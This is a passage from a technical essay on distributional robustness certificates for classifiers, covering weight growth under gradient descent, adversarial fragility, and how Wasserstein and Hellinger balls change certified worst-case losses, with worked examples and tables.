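
The source loss and the worst-case loss fall together until about time 10, when the worst-case loss reaches its minimum at $w=\log 9\approx 2.2$. Training past this point keeps lowering the source loss but raises the worst-case loss. By $w\approx 6.9$, at about time 1,000, the worst-case loss is back to 0.693, the value for a model that ignores its input.

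The boundary hasn't moved. Each example has a margin of 1, so the adversary can push at most 10% of the data to the boundary, and the worst-case error is 10% for every positive weight. The worst-case loss increases only because of the model becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

In this formula, the robust objective is the ERM objective plus a penalty on the size of the weight. Many practitioners already add a weight penalty to ERM, so they get some of this protection.

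### Growth of weights during training

The same thing happens with any number of inputs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models trained by gradient descent on linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear boundary classifies perfectly. For the logistic loss and others with a similar exponential tail, they proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

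$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\text{a remainder that grows much more slowly},$$

where $\hat w$ is a fixed vector. The source loss falls like $1/t$ and the weights grow like $\log t$. Combined with Gao and colleagues' formula, this means that the worst-case loss in the average-distance ball eventually grows like $\rho\log t$, however small the radius.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses the difference between the scale of the weights and their direction. The direction determines where the boundary lies and therefore which examples the model gets wrong. The scale, which is what diverges, affects only the model's confidence.

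Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs). The table gives the norm of the network's last layer of weights.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

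Validation images are new images from the same source as the training images, with no adversary involved. The loss on them more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Soudry and colleagues attribute the rise in loss to the few images the network still gets wrong. As the weights grow, the loss on each of those images grows too, which raises the average. They advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the classifier may still be improving while that loss rises.

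Mehra and colleagues certify cross-entropy for shifts in the features fed to the last layer, so that layer's weights directly affect the certified loss. Dividing distances by $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ doesn't remove this effect. If the last layer's weights and offsets all double, neither the boundary nor $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ changes, but the loss on the wrong side of the boundary roughly doubles. A network can therefore have a higher certified loss at the same normalised distance just because it trained for longer and its weights grew.

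### Flat at the data, steep further away

A confident model's fragility is also easy to miss because its loss is almost flat at the data. The slope of the one-weight model's loss there is $w/(1+e^w)$, which is 0.24 at $w=2$ but only 0.00045 at $w=10$. Bartl and colleagues propose the root-mean-square slope as a simple measure of a neural network's robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. By that measure, the model with $w=10$ is about 500 times as robust as the model with $w=2$.

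The next table compares the gradient estimate with the true worst-case loss in the squared-distance ball used in the earlier sections.

| Radius | Estimate, $w=2$ | Worst case, $w=2$ | Estimate, $w=10$ | Worst case, $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.313 | 0.0003 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 2.500 |

At radius 0.1 the confident model has the lower worst-case loss, though that loss is about 275 times the estimate. At radius 0.5 its worst-case loss is twice the other model's. A test at a very small radius would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone who cares about larger shifts.

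The adversary gets past the flat region by moving a few examples a long way. Moving a share $q$ of the data a distance $u$ uses $qu^2$ of the budget $\rho^2$. If $u$ is greater than 1, each moved example crosses the boundary and its loss rises to about $10(u-1)$. The total gain is then

$$q\cdot 10(u-1)=\rho^2\,\frac{10(u-1)}{u^2},$$

which is greatest at $u=2$, where it equals $2.5\rho^2$. Setting $\gamma=2.5$ in the duality formula gives an upper bound that is practically the same, so no other strategy does noticeably better. At radius 0.1 the adversary moves a quarter of one per cent of the data. A moved example from $+1$ ends up at $-1$, exactly where the examples of the other class lie.

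Chu notes that the gradient formula holds only as the radius goes to zero and is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For $w=10$, it is accurate only up to a radius of about 0.0001. Adding more derivatives hardly helps. A second-order term for the curvature of the loss at the data raises the estimate at radius 1 from 0.0005 to about 0.003, far below the worst-case loss of 2.5. Sauldubois proves a second-order expansion, but its assumptions include a slope bounded away from zero at the data, and the slope approaches zero as the model becomes more confident.

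The flat region can also make a gradient search miss the worst move. Sinha and colleagues guarantee that the search succeeds when $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, which requires $\gamma$ to be at least 12.5 when $w=10$. At $\gamma=1$ there is no guarantee, and a search that starts at the data stops after a move of about 0.0002, although the worst move is 5 units long.

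### When the boundary is already well placed

High confidence raises the worst-case cross-entropy, but the worst-case error is high only if the decision boundary is close to the data. In linear models, gradient descent on separable data tends to avoid such a boundary. The vector $\hat w$ in Soudry and colleagues' theorem is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

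The explanation starts from the exponential tail of the loss. Once the model classifies every example correctly, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, the model's output in favour of the right label. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient, and the boundary turns until it is as far from them as possible. If the smallest margin is $m$, moving any example to the boundary uses at least $m^2$ per unit of mass, out of a total of $\rho^2$, so the worst-case error on the training data is at most $\rho^2/m^2$. Among linear models, the maximum-margin boundary minimises this bound.

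Later work shows how far the result extends. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that the limit of gradient descent does not depend on the starting point or the step size, as long as the steps are bounded. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves the same kind of convergence for large constant steps, which can make training unstable. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Nacson, Savarese and colleagues extended the result to linear networks of any depth but found that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

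However, the boundary improves slowly. The shortfall from the maximum margin shrinks like $1/\log t$ while the loss falls like $1/t$, so the loss may have to become exponentially small before the boundary is close to its limit. If training stops when the loss looks negligible, the boundary may still be too close to some of the data.

Least-squares regression is another favourable case. Here a linear model with weights $a$ predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. Bartl and colleagues cite a formula by Blanchet and colleagues from which the worst-case loss in the squared-distance ball is

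$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{source loss}}+\rho\|a\|\Big)^2.$$

For models that fit the training data perfectly, this is $\rho^2\|a\|^2$, so the best of them is the one with the smallest weights. Gradient descent from zero finds that model, as Soudry and colleagues recall. ERM is then as robust at every radius as any perfect fit can be, although its objective has no robustness term. For some uncertainty sets defined with a different distance, the ordinary ERM solution is even optimal.

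### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Some nonlinear networks don't behave this well. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The training set has $m$ examples in $d$ dimensions, all of length $\sqrt d$ and nearly at right angles to one another, with a sizeable fraction in each of two classes.

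A network can be made robust on such data by giving each example its own hidden unit, which is inactive on all the others. An adversary must then move an example by a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$ to change its prediction. No network could improve on this distance by more than a constant factor, since the examples are only about that far apart.

They then proved that if gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) drives the loss to zero, it converges to a network that a much smaller change to the input can fool. Subtracting a single vector, with length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, from the examples of one class and adding it to those of the other flips every prediction. When the examples are almost exactly orthogonal and $m$ is proportional to $d$, this length stays roughly constant as $d$ grows, while the robust network's margins grow like $\sqrt d$.

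The proof relies on earlier theorems about which weights gradient flow tends towards. These weights satisfy the first-order conditions for being the smallest that give the right label a score of at least 1 on every example. With a fixed score, small weights mean a wide margin in a linear model but can mean a narrow one in a ReLU network.

In a simple case from their paper, each of $d=10{,}000$ examples lies on its own axis at distance 100 from the origin, with half in each class. The robust network gives every unit a negative offset, so an example must move at least 50 before any other unit becomes active. A second network halves the units' input weights and sets the offsets to zero, which leaves every example's score unchanged. But every example now sits exactly on the threshold of the other 9,999 units, and a small move can activate all 5,000 units of the opposite class together. Their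 small contributions add up to cancel the correct score after a move of length $\sqrt2\approx1.4$.

Therefore, although both networks classify the source perfectly, the second network's worst-case error at a radius of $\sqrt2$ is 100%, while the robust network's is at most $2/50^2=0.08\%$.

The theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$ random examples, so Vardi and colleagues also tested the effect on larger training sets. They trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Adding a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the predicted class of every example with a score near the minimum, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

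The labels in these experiments were random, so the network had no pattern to learn, and the theorem covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both limits by studying clustered data, where the cluster centres are nearly at right angles and all examples in a cluster share a label. It proves that gradient flow then finds networks with one hidden layer that classify new examples well but can be fooled by small changes to the input, even though robust networks exist. Low error on new data from the source therefore doesn't show that the boundary is well placed.

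### Predictive but fragile features

In the networks above, the fragile solution and the robust one fit the data equally well, but in other cases the fragile solution fits better. Suppose each example has two features, A and B, and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Feature A equals $20y$ for 95% of examples and $-20y$ for the rest. Feature B equals $4y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of B almost always matches the label, but an adversary can typically reverse it by moving B by about 4, whereas reversing the sign of A takes a move of more than 20.

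Logistic regression with unlimited data gives B a weight of 8 and A a weight of about 0.15. Its error is about 0.001%, compared with 5% for a model that uses A alone. An adversary with a radius of 4.5 can raise the ERM model's error to 100%, but can raise the A-only model's error to only about 10%. This time ERM has a unique solution, and the robust alternative has a much higher source loss, so gaining robustness means giving up ordinary accuracy.

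Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image data contain many features like B. They took training images, altered each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, almost every image in the new dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this dataset classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered images.

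The experiment doesn't show that all fragility comes from such features. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A new network trained on images altered this way learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Some fragile directions are therefore quirks of one trained network, and a network can become robust to these without necessarily giving up any predictive information.

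### Fitting noise with too few parameters

A model may also be steep because it has too few parameters to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level allows without memorisation. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that the Lipschitz constant of any such model is at least

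$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Roughly $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. Under many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so any one smooth function has only a tiny chance of matching the random noise in $n$ labels. A model class with few parameters doesn't contain enough different functions for one of them to be likely to match.

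CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 150 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 10 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4. This estimate is rough because the theorem assumes inputs spread out over all $d$ dimensions, and natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

The law holds for every training method, so the steepness comes from fitting the noise with a small model, not from gradient descent. The law gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. A model with more than $nd$ parameters can be smooth, but ERM may still choose a steep one, and extra width did not help in Vardi and colleagues' experiments. The Lipschitz constant is also the model's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the data. It therefore matters more for a ball that limits the average distance than for one that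 limits the average squared distance, where long moves use up the budget quickly.

### Results for deep networks

The gradient expansion applies to networks of any depth whose loss is smooth enough in the input. Standard ReLU networks don't quite meet this condition, because their slope jumps wherever a unit becomes active.

Weight growth has also been proved for deep ReLU networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Vardi and colleagues use a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky for these networks: if gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss ever classifies all the training examples correctly with a total loss below 1, the loss then goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues had proved a more limited result, for a deep network in which only one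 layer changes and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off.

Much less is certain about where a deep network's boundary lies. The homogeneous theorem describes the weights, and it is hard to work out from them how far inputs are from the boundary. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues have done this for networks with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal examples or clusters. For deeper networks, the evidence that boundaries are fragile is experimental, such as the successful attacks on ERM models in the previous section and the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues.

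The limit also depends on the optimiser. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent left the limit unchanged, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different boundary from the maximum-margin one. The proofs describe training that never stops. In the one-weight model, going from $w=5$ to $w=10$ takes over 140 times as long as reaching $w=5$, so training of a real network may stop while its weights and worst-case loss are still well below what the limit suggests.

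## Does the answer depend on how distance between distributions is measured?

When Mehra and colleagues write that ERM gives small certified robustness, they are using a ball that limits the root-mean-square distance moved in representation space. With a different distance, the same model trained on the same data can have a much higher worst-case loss, a much lower one, or none at all.

### Average, root-mean-square or largest move

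The Wasserstein distance comes in a family with one member for each order $p\ge 1$:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z,z_0)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two examples, which is infinite if their labels differ. $W_1$ is the average distance moved, and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance. As $p$ grows, $W_p$ approaches $W_\infty$, the largest distance any mass moves. A pointwise attack is constrained by a limit on this largest distance.

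However the data are moved, the average distance moved is at most the root-mean-square distance, which is at most the largest distance. At equal radius, the $W_1$ ball therefore contains the $W_2$ ball, which contains the $W_\infty$ ball, so the worst-case loss cannot increase from $W_1$ to $W_2$ to $W_\infty$. The table gives the worst-case error for the four points with margins 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.

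| Radius | $W_1$ (average) | $W_2$ (root-mean-square) | $W_\infty$ (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 25% |
| 1 | 79.2% | 67.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The relative differences between the columns are largest at small radii. While only the example nearest the boundary moves, the share of all the data that reaches the boundary is $\rho/m$ in the $W_1$ ball and $(\rho/m)^2$ in the $W_2$ ball, where $m$ is that example's margin. In the $W_\infty$ ball, no data reaches the boundary until $\rho$ equals $m$. So the complaint that the worst-case error is high even close to the source distribution is strongest for $W_1$ and weakest for $W_\infty$.

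The choice of distance can also change which of two models is more robust. In the previous section's logistic model, ERM training pushes the single weight $w$ from 2 towards 10 and beyond. These are the model's worst-case cross-entropies at radius 0.1.

| Weight | Source loss | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

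Longer training triples the worst-case loss in the $W_1$ ball and lowers it in the other two. The damaging move from the previous section, which sends 1% of the data a distance of 10, fits in the $W_1$ ball but not in the $W_2$ ball, because its average squared distance is 1, a hundred times the $W_2$ budget of 0.01.

Something similar may happen with real networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, attacked image classifiers in all three balls. The next table gives the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached. Networks A and B have the same architecture and classify CIFAR-10, and network C classifies ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The radius is 8/255 for A and B and 4/255 for C.

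| Network | Unmodified images | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.44% | 67.17% | 36.91% | 23.81% |
| B | 93.69% | 63.84% | 46.04% | 36.27% |
| C | 78.62% | 58.00% | 30.96% | 17.96% |

A does better than B under the pointwise attack and clearly worse under the two distributional attacks. An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a stronger attack might change the order again. All three networks were trained against attacks, and the table has no ERM model for comparison.

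Le and colleagues point out that many certificates based on a Lipschitz constant cover the $W_1$ ball, while the standard benchmarks test only pointwise attacks. A $W_1$ certificate is also valid for the two smaller balls. But the certified loss will differ from the loss under a pointwise attack even if the bound is tight, because the attack explores a smaller set.

The distance $d$ between two images must also be chosen. For the attacks in the table, it is the largest change in any one pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 that the same paper uses for Euclidean attacks. A certificate for one of these limits therefore gives little information about robustness under the other.

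### Balls that only reweight the data

Another family of distances compares how much probability two distributions give to the same examples. An $f$-divergence is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[f(r(z))\big],$$

where $r(z)$ is the probability that the target $P$ gives to an example divided by the probability that the source $Q$ gives it, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence.

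*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies balls of this kind, in which the target distribution cannot assign probability where the source has none. For example, an adversary can make existing night-time photographs ten times as common, but it cannot create new ones by darkening daytime photographs.

The worst-case error for the four points is then 0% at every radius, because the model misclassifies none of them, so the adversary has no mistakes to make more common. The error would still be 0% if the boundary passed a millionth of a unit from every point.

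Reweighting balls also leave out shifts that even a small Wasserstein ball includes. If each of the four points moves by 0.001, the new distribution is within Wasserstein distance 0.001 of the old one but outside every reweighting ball around it. A certificate for either kind of ball therefore does not imply one for the other.

With cross-entropy, the reweighted loss is rarely exactly zero, but it can't exceed the highest loss on any single source example. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly therefore look robust to reweighting of that data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports that, for reweighting by predefined groups, a model whose average training loss is close to zero also has a worst-group training loss close to zero. Such a model can still fail consistently on atypical groups, because it generalises poorly to new examples from them. A reweighting certificate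 centred on the training set would not detect this failure, so the centre has to be held-out data or the true source.

### When ERM is already optimal

Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification error and an $f$-divergence ball, a model with a lower source error also has a lower worst-case error. Robust training therefore can't improve on the model that minimises source error. This seems to contradict the claim about ERM.

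To see why, suppose a model gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the source wrong and the adversary wants to raise that share to $e$. It gains nothing by treating two wrong examples differently. Since $f$ is convex, giving all the wrong examples their average weight leaves the error as it was and doesn't increase the divergence. The same holds for the correctly classified examples. So the adversary multiplies the weight of every wrong example by $e/\varepsilon$ and that of every other example by $(1-e)/(1-\varepsilon)$, subject to

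$$\varepsilon f\!\Big(\frac{e}{\varepsilon}\Big)+(1-\varepsilon)f\!\Big(\frac{1-e}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the ball. The model enters this condition only through $\varepsilon$. Its margins play no part, and neither does the kind of mistake it makes.

Suppose a second model has a higher source error than the first. If that error is below $e$, raising it to $e$ takes less reweighting than it did for the first model, so the adversary can use the remaining budget to raise it further. If it is already $e$ or more, the adversary's reweighting raises it further too. Either way, the second model has the higher worst-case error, unless the first model's worst-case error is already 100%.

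For the Pearson divergence the condition gives an explicit answer, as long as it is at most 100%:

$$e=\varepsilon+\sqrt{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At $\delta=0.5$, a source error of 1% can rise to 8.0%, and one of 5% to 20.4%. Even the best model can have a high worst-case error over a ball of this radius.

The theorem is about error rates, but ERM usually minimises a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues proved two further results for common training losses. With unlimited data, a differentiable $f$ and no restriction on the model, some model that minimises the worst-case loss makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source. With a finite sample and a model that outputs a single score, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ERM could settle with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives more weight to the examples the model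 gets most wrong, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On each of eight datasets, they trained one linear classifier by ERM and another by robust training against a Kullback–Leibler ball with $\delta=0.5$. The robust classifier had higher average test error on all eight, though sometimes only slightly. The error rose from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST, and from 25.2% to 30.8% on a dataset of satellite measurements. The theorem implies that the worst-case error over reweightings of the test data also rose, although robust training was meant to reduce it.

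The proof assumes the adversary can reweight every example separately. It fails if the adversary must reweight whole classes together, because two models with the same total error can spread their mistakes over the classes differently. Hu and colleagues also trained for this narrower kind of shift. On the adult dataset, this lowered the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%, so ERM was not optimal for this kind of shift. ERM also stops being optimal if the adversary can move examples, because margins then matter again.

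### A certificate based on overlap

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, built a certificate on the Hellinger distance, an $f$-divergence that remains finite when the target contains some examples the source never produces. If the target has density $p$ and the source density $q$, they define it by

$$H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2=1-\int\sqrt{p\,q}.$$

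The last integral is the overlap of the two square-root densities. $H$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Some texts leave out the factor of ½, which multiplies every distance by $\sqrt2$.

The certificate treats the square roots of the source and target densities as vectors. Each vector has length 1 because a density integrates to 1, and their inner product is the overlap between the distributions, $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. A limit on $H$ therefore limits the angle between the vectors. Weber and colleagues add a third vector, the source vector multiplied at each example by $M-\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $M$ is the largest possible loss.

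The inner products of three vectors form a 3×3 table called a Gram matrix, whose determinant can never be negative. Here the average and variance of the source loss, together with the overlap, determine every entry except the inner product of the target vector with the third vector. The determinant is a quadratic function of that unknown, so the unknown must lie between the two roots. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns this range into a limit on the target loss. If the source loss has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss on every target within Hellinger distance $H$ is at most

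$$\mu+2H(1-H^2)\sqrt{2-H^2}\;\sigma+H^2(2-H^2)\Big[M-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\Big],$$

provided $H$ is not too large.

This bound requires only the model's losses on source data and the value of $M$. It applies to a black-box network of any size and doesn't rely on a search for worst-case inputs, which might stop too early. However, the loss must have an upper limit, which rules out ordinary cross-entropy.

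For error rates, $M=1$ and the variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so the bound simplifies to a sum of two angles:

$$\text{target error}\;\le\;\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\arccos(1-H^2)\big).$$

With a source error of 5% and $H=0.1$, the angles are 12.9° and 8.1°, and the squared sine of their sum is 12.9%. An adversary can reach this error exactly by making the misclassified examples about 2.6 times as common, so the bound is tight for the Hellinger ball. Once the angles add up to more than 90°, the worst-case error is 100%.

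| Source error | $H=0.1$ | $H=0.25$ | $H=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 19.4% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 30.1% | 66.0% |

The first row isn't zero because the Hellinger ball also contains distributions with new examples. At $H=0.1$, a target can put 1.99% of its mass on examples that the source never produces, and a model might get all of them wrong. If the new examples can be anywhere, the worst-case error for the four points is therefore 1.99%, even if the margins were a thousand times wider. As in the theorem by Hu and colleagues, the model with the lowest source error has the lowest certified error.

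Weber and colleagues computed certificates for large networks, including EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and the language model BERT on Yelp reviews. They certified classification error and the Jensen–Shannon loss, a bounded alternative to cross-entropy. The certificates hold with 99% probability, which accounts for error in estimating the mean and variance from a sample. Weber and colleagues can't centre the ball on the sample itself, as they could with the Wasserstein distance, because any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite set of points.

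They also drew 100,000 random class mixtures for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, and the measured errors stayed within the certified limits by a clear margin. Random mixtures seldom come close to the worst one, and the ball contains many shifts besides changes in class frequency.

In another experiment the certificate was close to the measured error. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the test images had the colours swapped. The classifier learned to go by colour, so it was perfect on the training images and failed on the test images. Weber and colleagues then mixed the two sets. When a tenth of the images have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance from the training distribution is about 0.23 and the bound for a perfect classifier is 10%, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that relies only on colour.

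### One shift, two certificates

Weber and colleagues compared their bound with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues and with one based on a Lipschitz constant. They used two classes of points in a plane, centred 2 units to the left and right of the origin, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The target moved every point by the same vector $\delta$, so that

$$W_2=\|\delta\|,\qquad H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}.$$

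The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became uninformative as the shift grew. Both older bounds also loosened for deeper or wider networks, while the Hellinger bound of Weber and colleagues hardly changed. Weber and colleagues conclude that their bound is considerably tighter.

Part of the difference could come from the balls themselves, which share this one shift but otherwise contain different distributions. To separate the two effects, we can replace the network with a vertical boundary halfway between the classes and compute the exact worst-case error in each ball. The table lists these errors for a sideways shift of 1 unit, first with the original noise and then with noise a quarter as large.

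| | Noise 1 | Noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 2.3% | about 0% |
| Error after the shift | 8.0% | 0.002% |
| Hellinger distance of the shift | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Worst-case error, Hellinger ball | 36% | 98% |
| Worst-case error, $W_2$ ball | 52% | 33% |

The Hellinger ball gives the lower number with the original noise, but the Wasserstein ball does with less noise. The Hellinger distance depends on overlap, and a modest shift can leave tightly clustered data with almost no overlap with the source. The Wasserstein distance is 1 at both noise levels. Images with little noise may resemble the second column, since blurring all of them could leave hardly any overlap with the originals.

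To apply a Hellinger certificate to a real target distribution, we also need to know how far away the target is. Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from data as largely an open problem. If only the class frequencies change, the distance can be calculated directly from them.

### Pixels or features

A Wasserstein certificate also depends on whether distance is measured in pixel space or representation space. Mehra and colleagues trained a model on digits rotated by 0° to 60°, and it classified about 95% of digits rotated by 75° correctly. In pixel space, the 75° digits were about 5 normalised units from the training digits. If these units are comparable to those in representation space, a Wasserstein ball of that radius contains distributions on which the model misclassifies every example, so the certified worst-case error would be 100%. That bound is correct but gives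 no information about the model's accuracy on the rotated digits.

Pixel distance is a poor guide here. Rotating a stroke moves its ink to different pixels, so the distance between the images is large even though a reader sees the same digit. Small changes spread over many pixels can alter the model's answer while leaving the image much closer to the original.

Sampling makes the problem worse. No two handwritten digits match pixel for pixel, so even two sets of images drawn from the same source lie some distance apart, and this distance shrinks slowly as the sets grow if the data has many dimensions. For the larger image datasets, Mehra and colleagues reduced the features from 512 dimensions to 128 to estimate distances more accurately.

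They prefer representation space, where training can bring the domains closer together. They expect certificates to become less useful in layers nearer the input, where the domains are harder to bring together. But in representation space, the network being certified also determines the distance, which has no natural scale. Dividing by the distance to the nearest misclassified points corrects for a uniform rescaling of the features, but not for stretching some features more than others.

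Suppose a network has two features, and its last layer uses only the first. A target shifts only the second feature, by 1, so every prediction stays the same. If the unit of distance is 2, the target's normalised distance is 0.5. Multiplying the second feature by 100 doesn't change the predictions, the margins, the unit or the worst-case error at any given radius. But it raises the target's normalised distance to 50, so the ball must be much larger to contain it, and the certified error rises from a moderate value to 100%. Two networks that make the same predictions can therefore have very different certified losses for the same target.

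A feature-space certificate can cover shifts in pixel space if one knows how much a change in the pixels can change the features. If moving an image by any distance moves its features by at most $K$ times that distance, every distribution within pixel distance $\rho$ of the source lies within feature distance $K\rho$. With $K=20$, covering a pixel shift of 0.1 takes a feature radius of 2. For a deep network $K$ is hard to compute, and a loose estimate makes the feature radius larger than necessary. Mehra and colleagues also report what they call input-space certified losses. They search over images for these, but still penalise each change by its distance in feature space, so the losses don't provide a guarantee for a given amount of change in the pixels.

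## When is a high certified loss the fault of a weak bound?

A certified loss can be higher than the true worst-case loss if the bound is loose, or lower if the calculation was incomplete, in which case it is not a bound.

Mehra and colleagues argue that the gaps they found come from damaging distributions and not from slack. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- The duality formula is exact, so its minimum over $\gamma$ equals the worst-case loss.
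- Their algorithm, Cert-DG, finds the worst move for every example and the best $\gamma$.
- Every distribution of features in the ball counts, whether or not any images produce those features.
- The sample at the centre of the ball represents the source.

The duality formula is the safest of these because cross-entropy on top of a linear layer easily meets the conditions for equality, but the rest need checking.

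### When the search is sure to succeed

For an example with features $z_0$ and label $y_0$, Cert-DG uses gradient steps to climb

$$\ell(Wz+b,\,y_0)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2.$$

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum if this function is concave, because a concave function has a single peak. The penalty curves downwards but cross-entropy curves upwards, so the function is concave only where the penalty's curvature is larger.

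Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities. The second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores form the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Its largest eigenvalue is at most $\frac12$, a value it takes when two classes have probability $\frac12$ each. Since the scores are $Wz+b$, the loss has curvature of at most $\frac12\|W\|^2$ in any direction of feature space, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector of length 1. The penalty has curvature $2\gamma$ in every direction. The function is therefore sure to be concave if

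$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\|W\|^2}{4}.$$

For smaller values of $\gamma$ there may be several peaks, and the one that gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts.

Sinha and colleagues apply the same kind of condition to a whole network, with a constant that limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. ReLU networks have no such constant, and finding the worst input for them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Mehra and colleagues avoid this by moving only the features. The last layer automatically has a finite constant, but $\gamma$ still has to be large enough to outweigh it.

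ERM makes this harder because the weights keep growing during training. In the CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The largest stretch can't exceed that norm, so the smallest $\gamma$ that meets the condition is at most 46 early in training and at most 189 at the end. The $\gamma$ that gives the exact worst-case loss falls as the radius grows, and at large radii it can be far below the range in which the search is sure to work.

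### Too low or too high

The one-weight logistic model with $w=10$, whose two examples each lie at distance 1 from the boundary, shows both kinds of error. It can be written as a last layer with weights of $+5$ and $-5$ for the two classes, so $\|W\|^2=50$ and the threshold is again $\gamma\ge 12.5$. The table gives the results of several calculations for a $W_2$ ball of radius 1.5.

| Calculation | $\gamma$ | Result | Valid upper bound? |
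|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 2.5 | 5.63 | Yes, with no slack |
| Search stuck at the data | 1 | 2.25 | No |
| Search with both examples moved by 1.5 | 3.31 | 5.01 | No |
| True maximum at a low $\gamma$ | 1 | 17.25 | Yes |
| Smallest $\gamma$ that ensures concavity | 12.5 | 28.13 | Yes |

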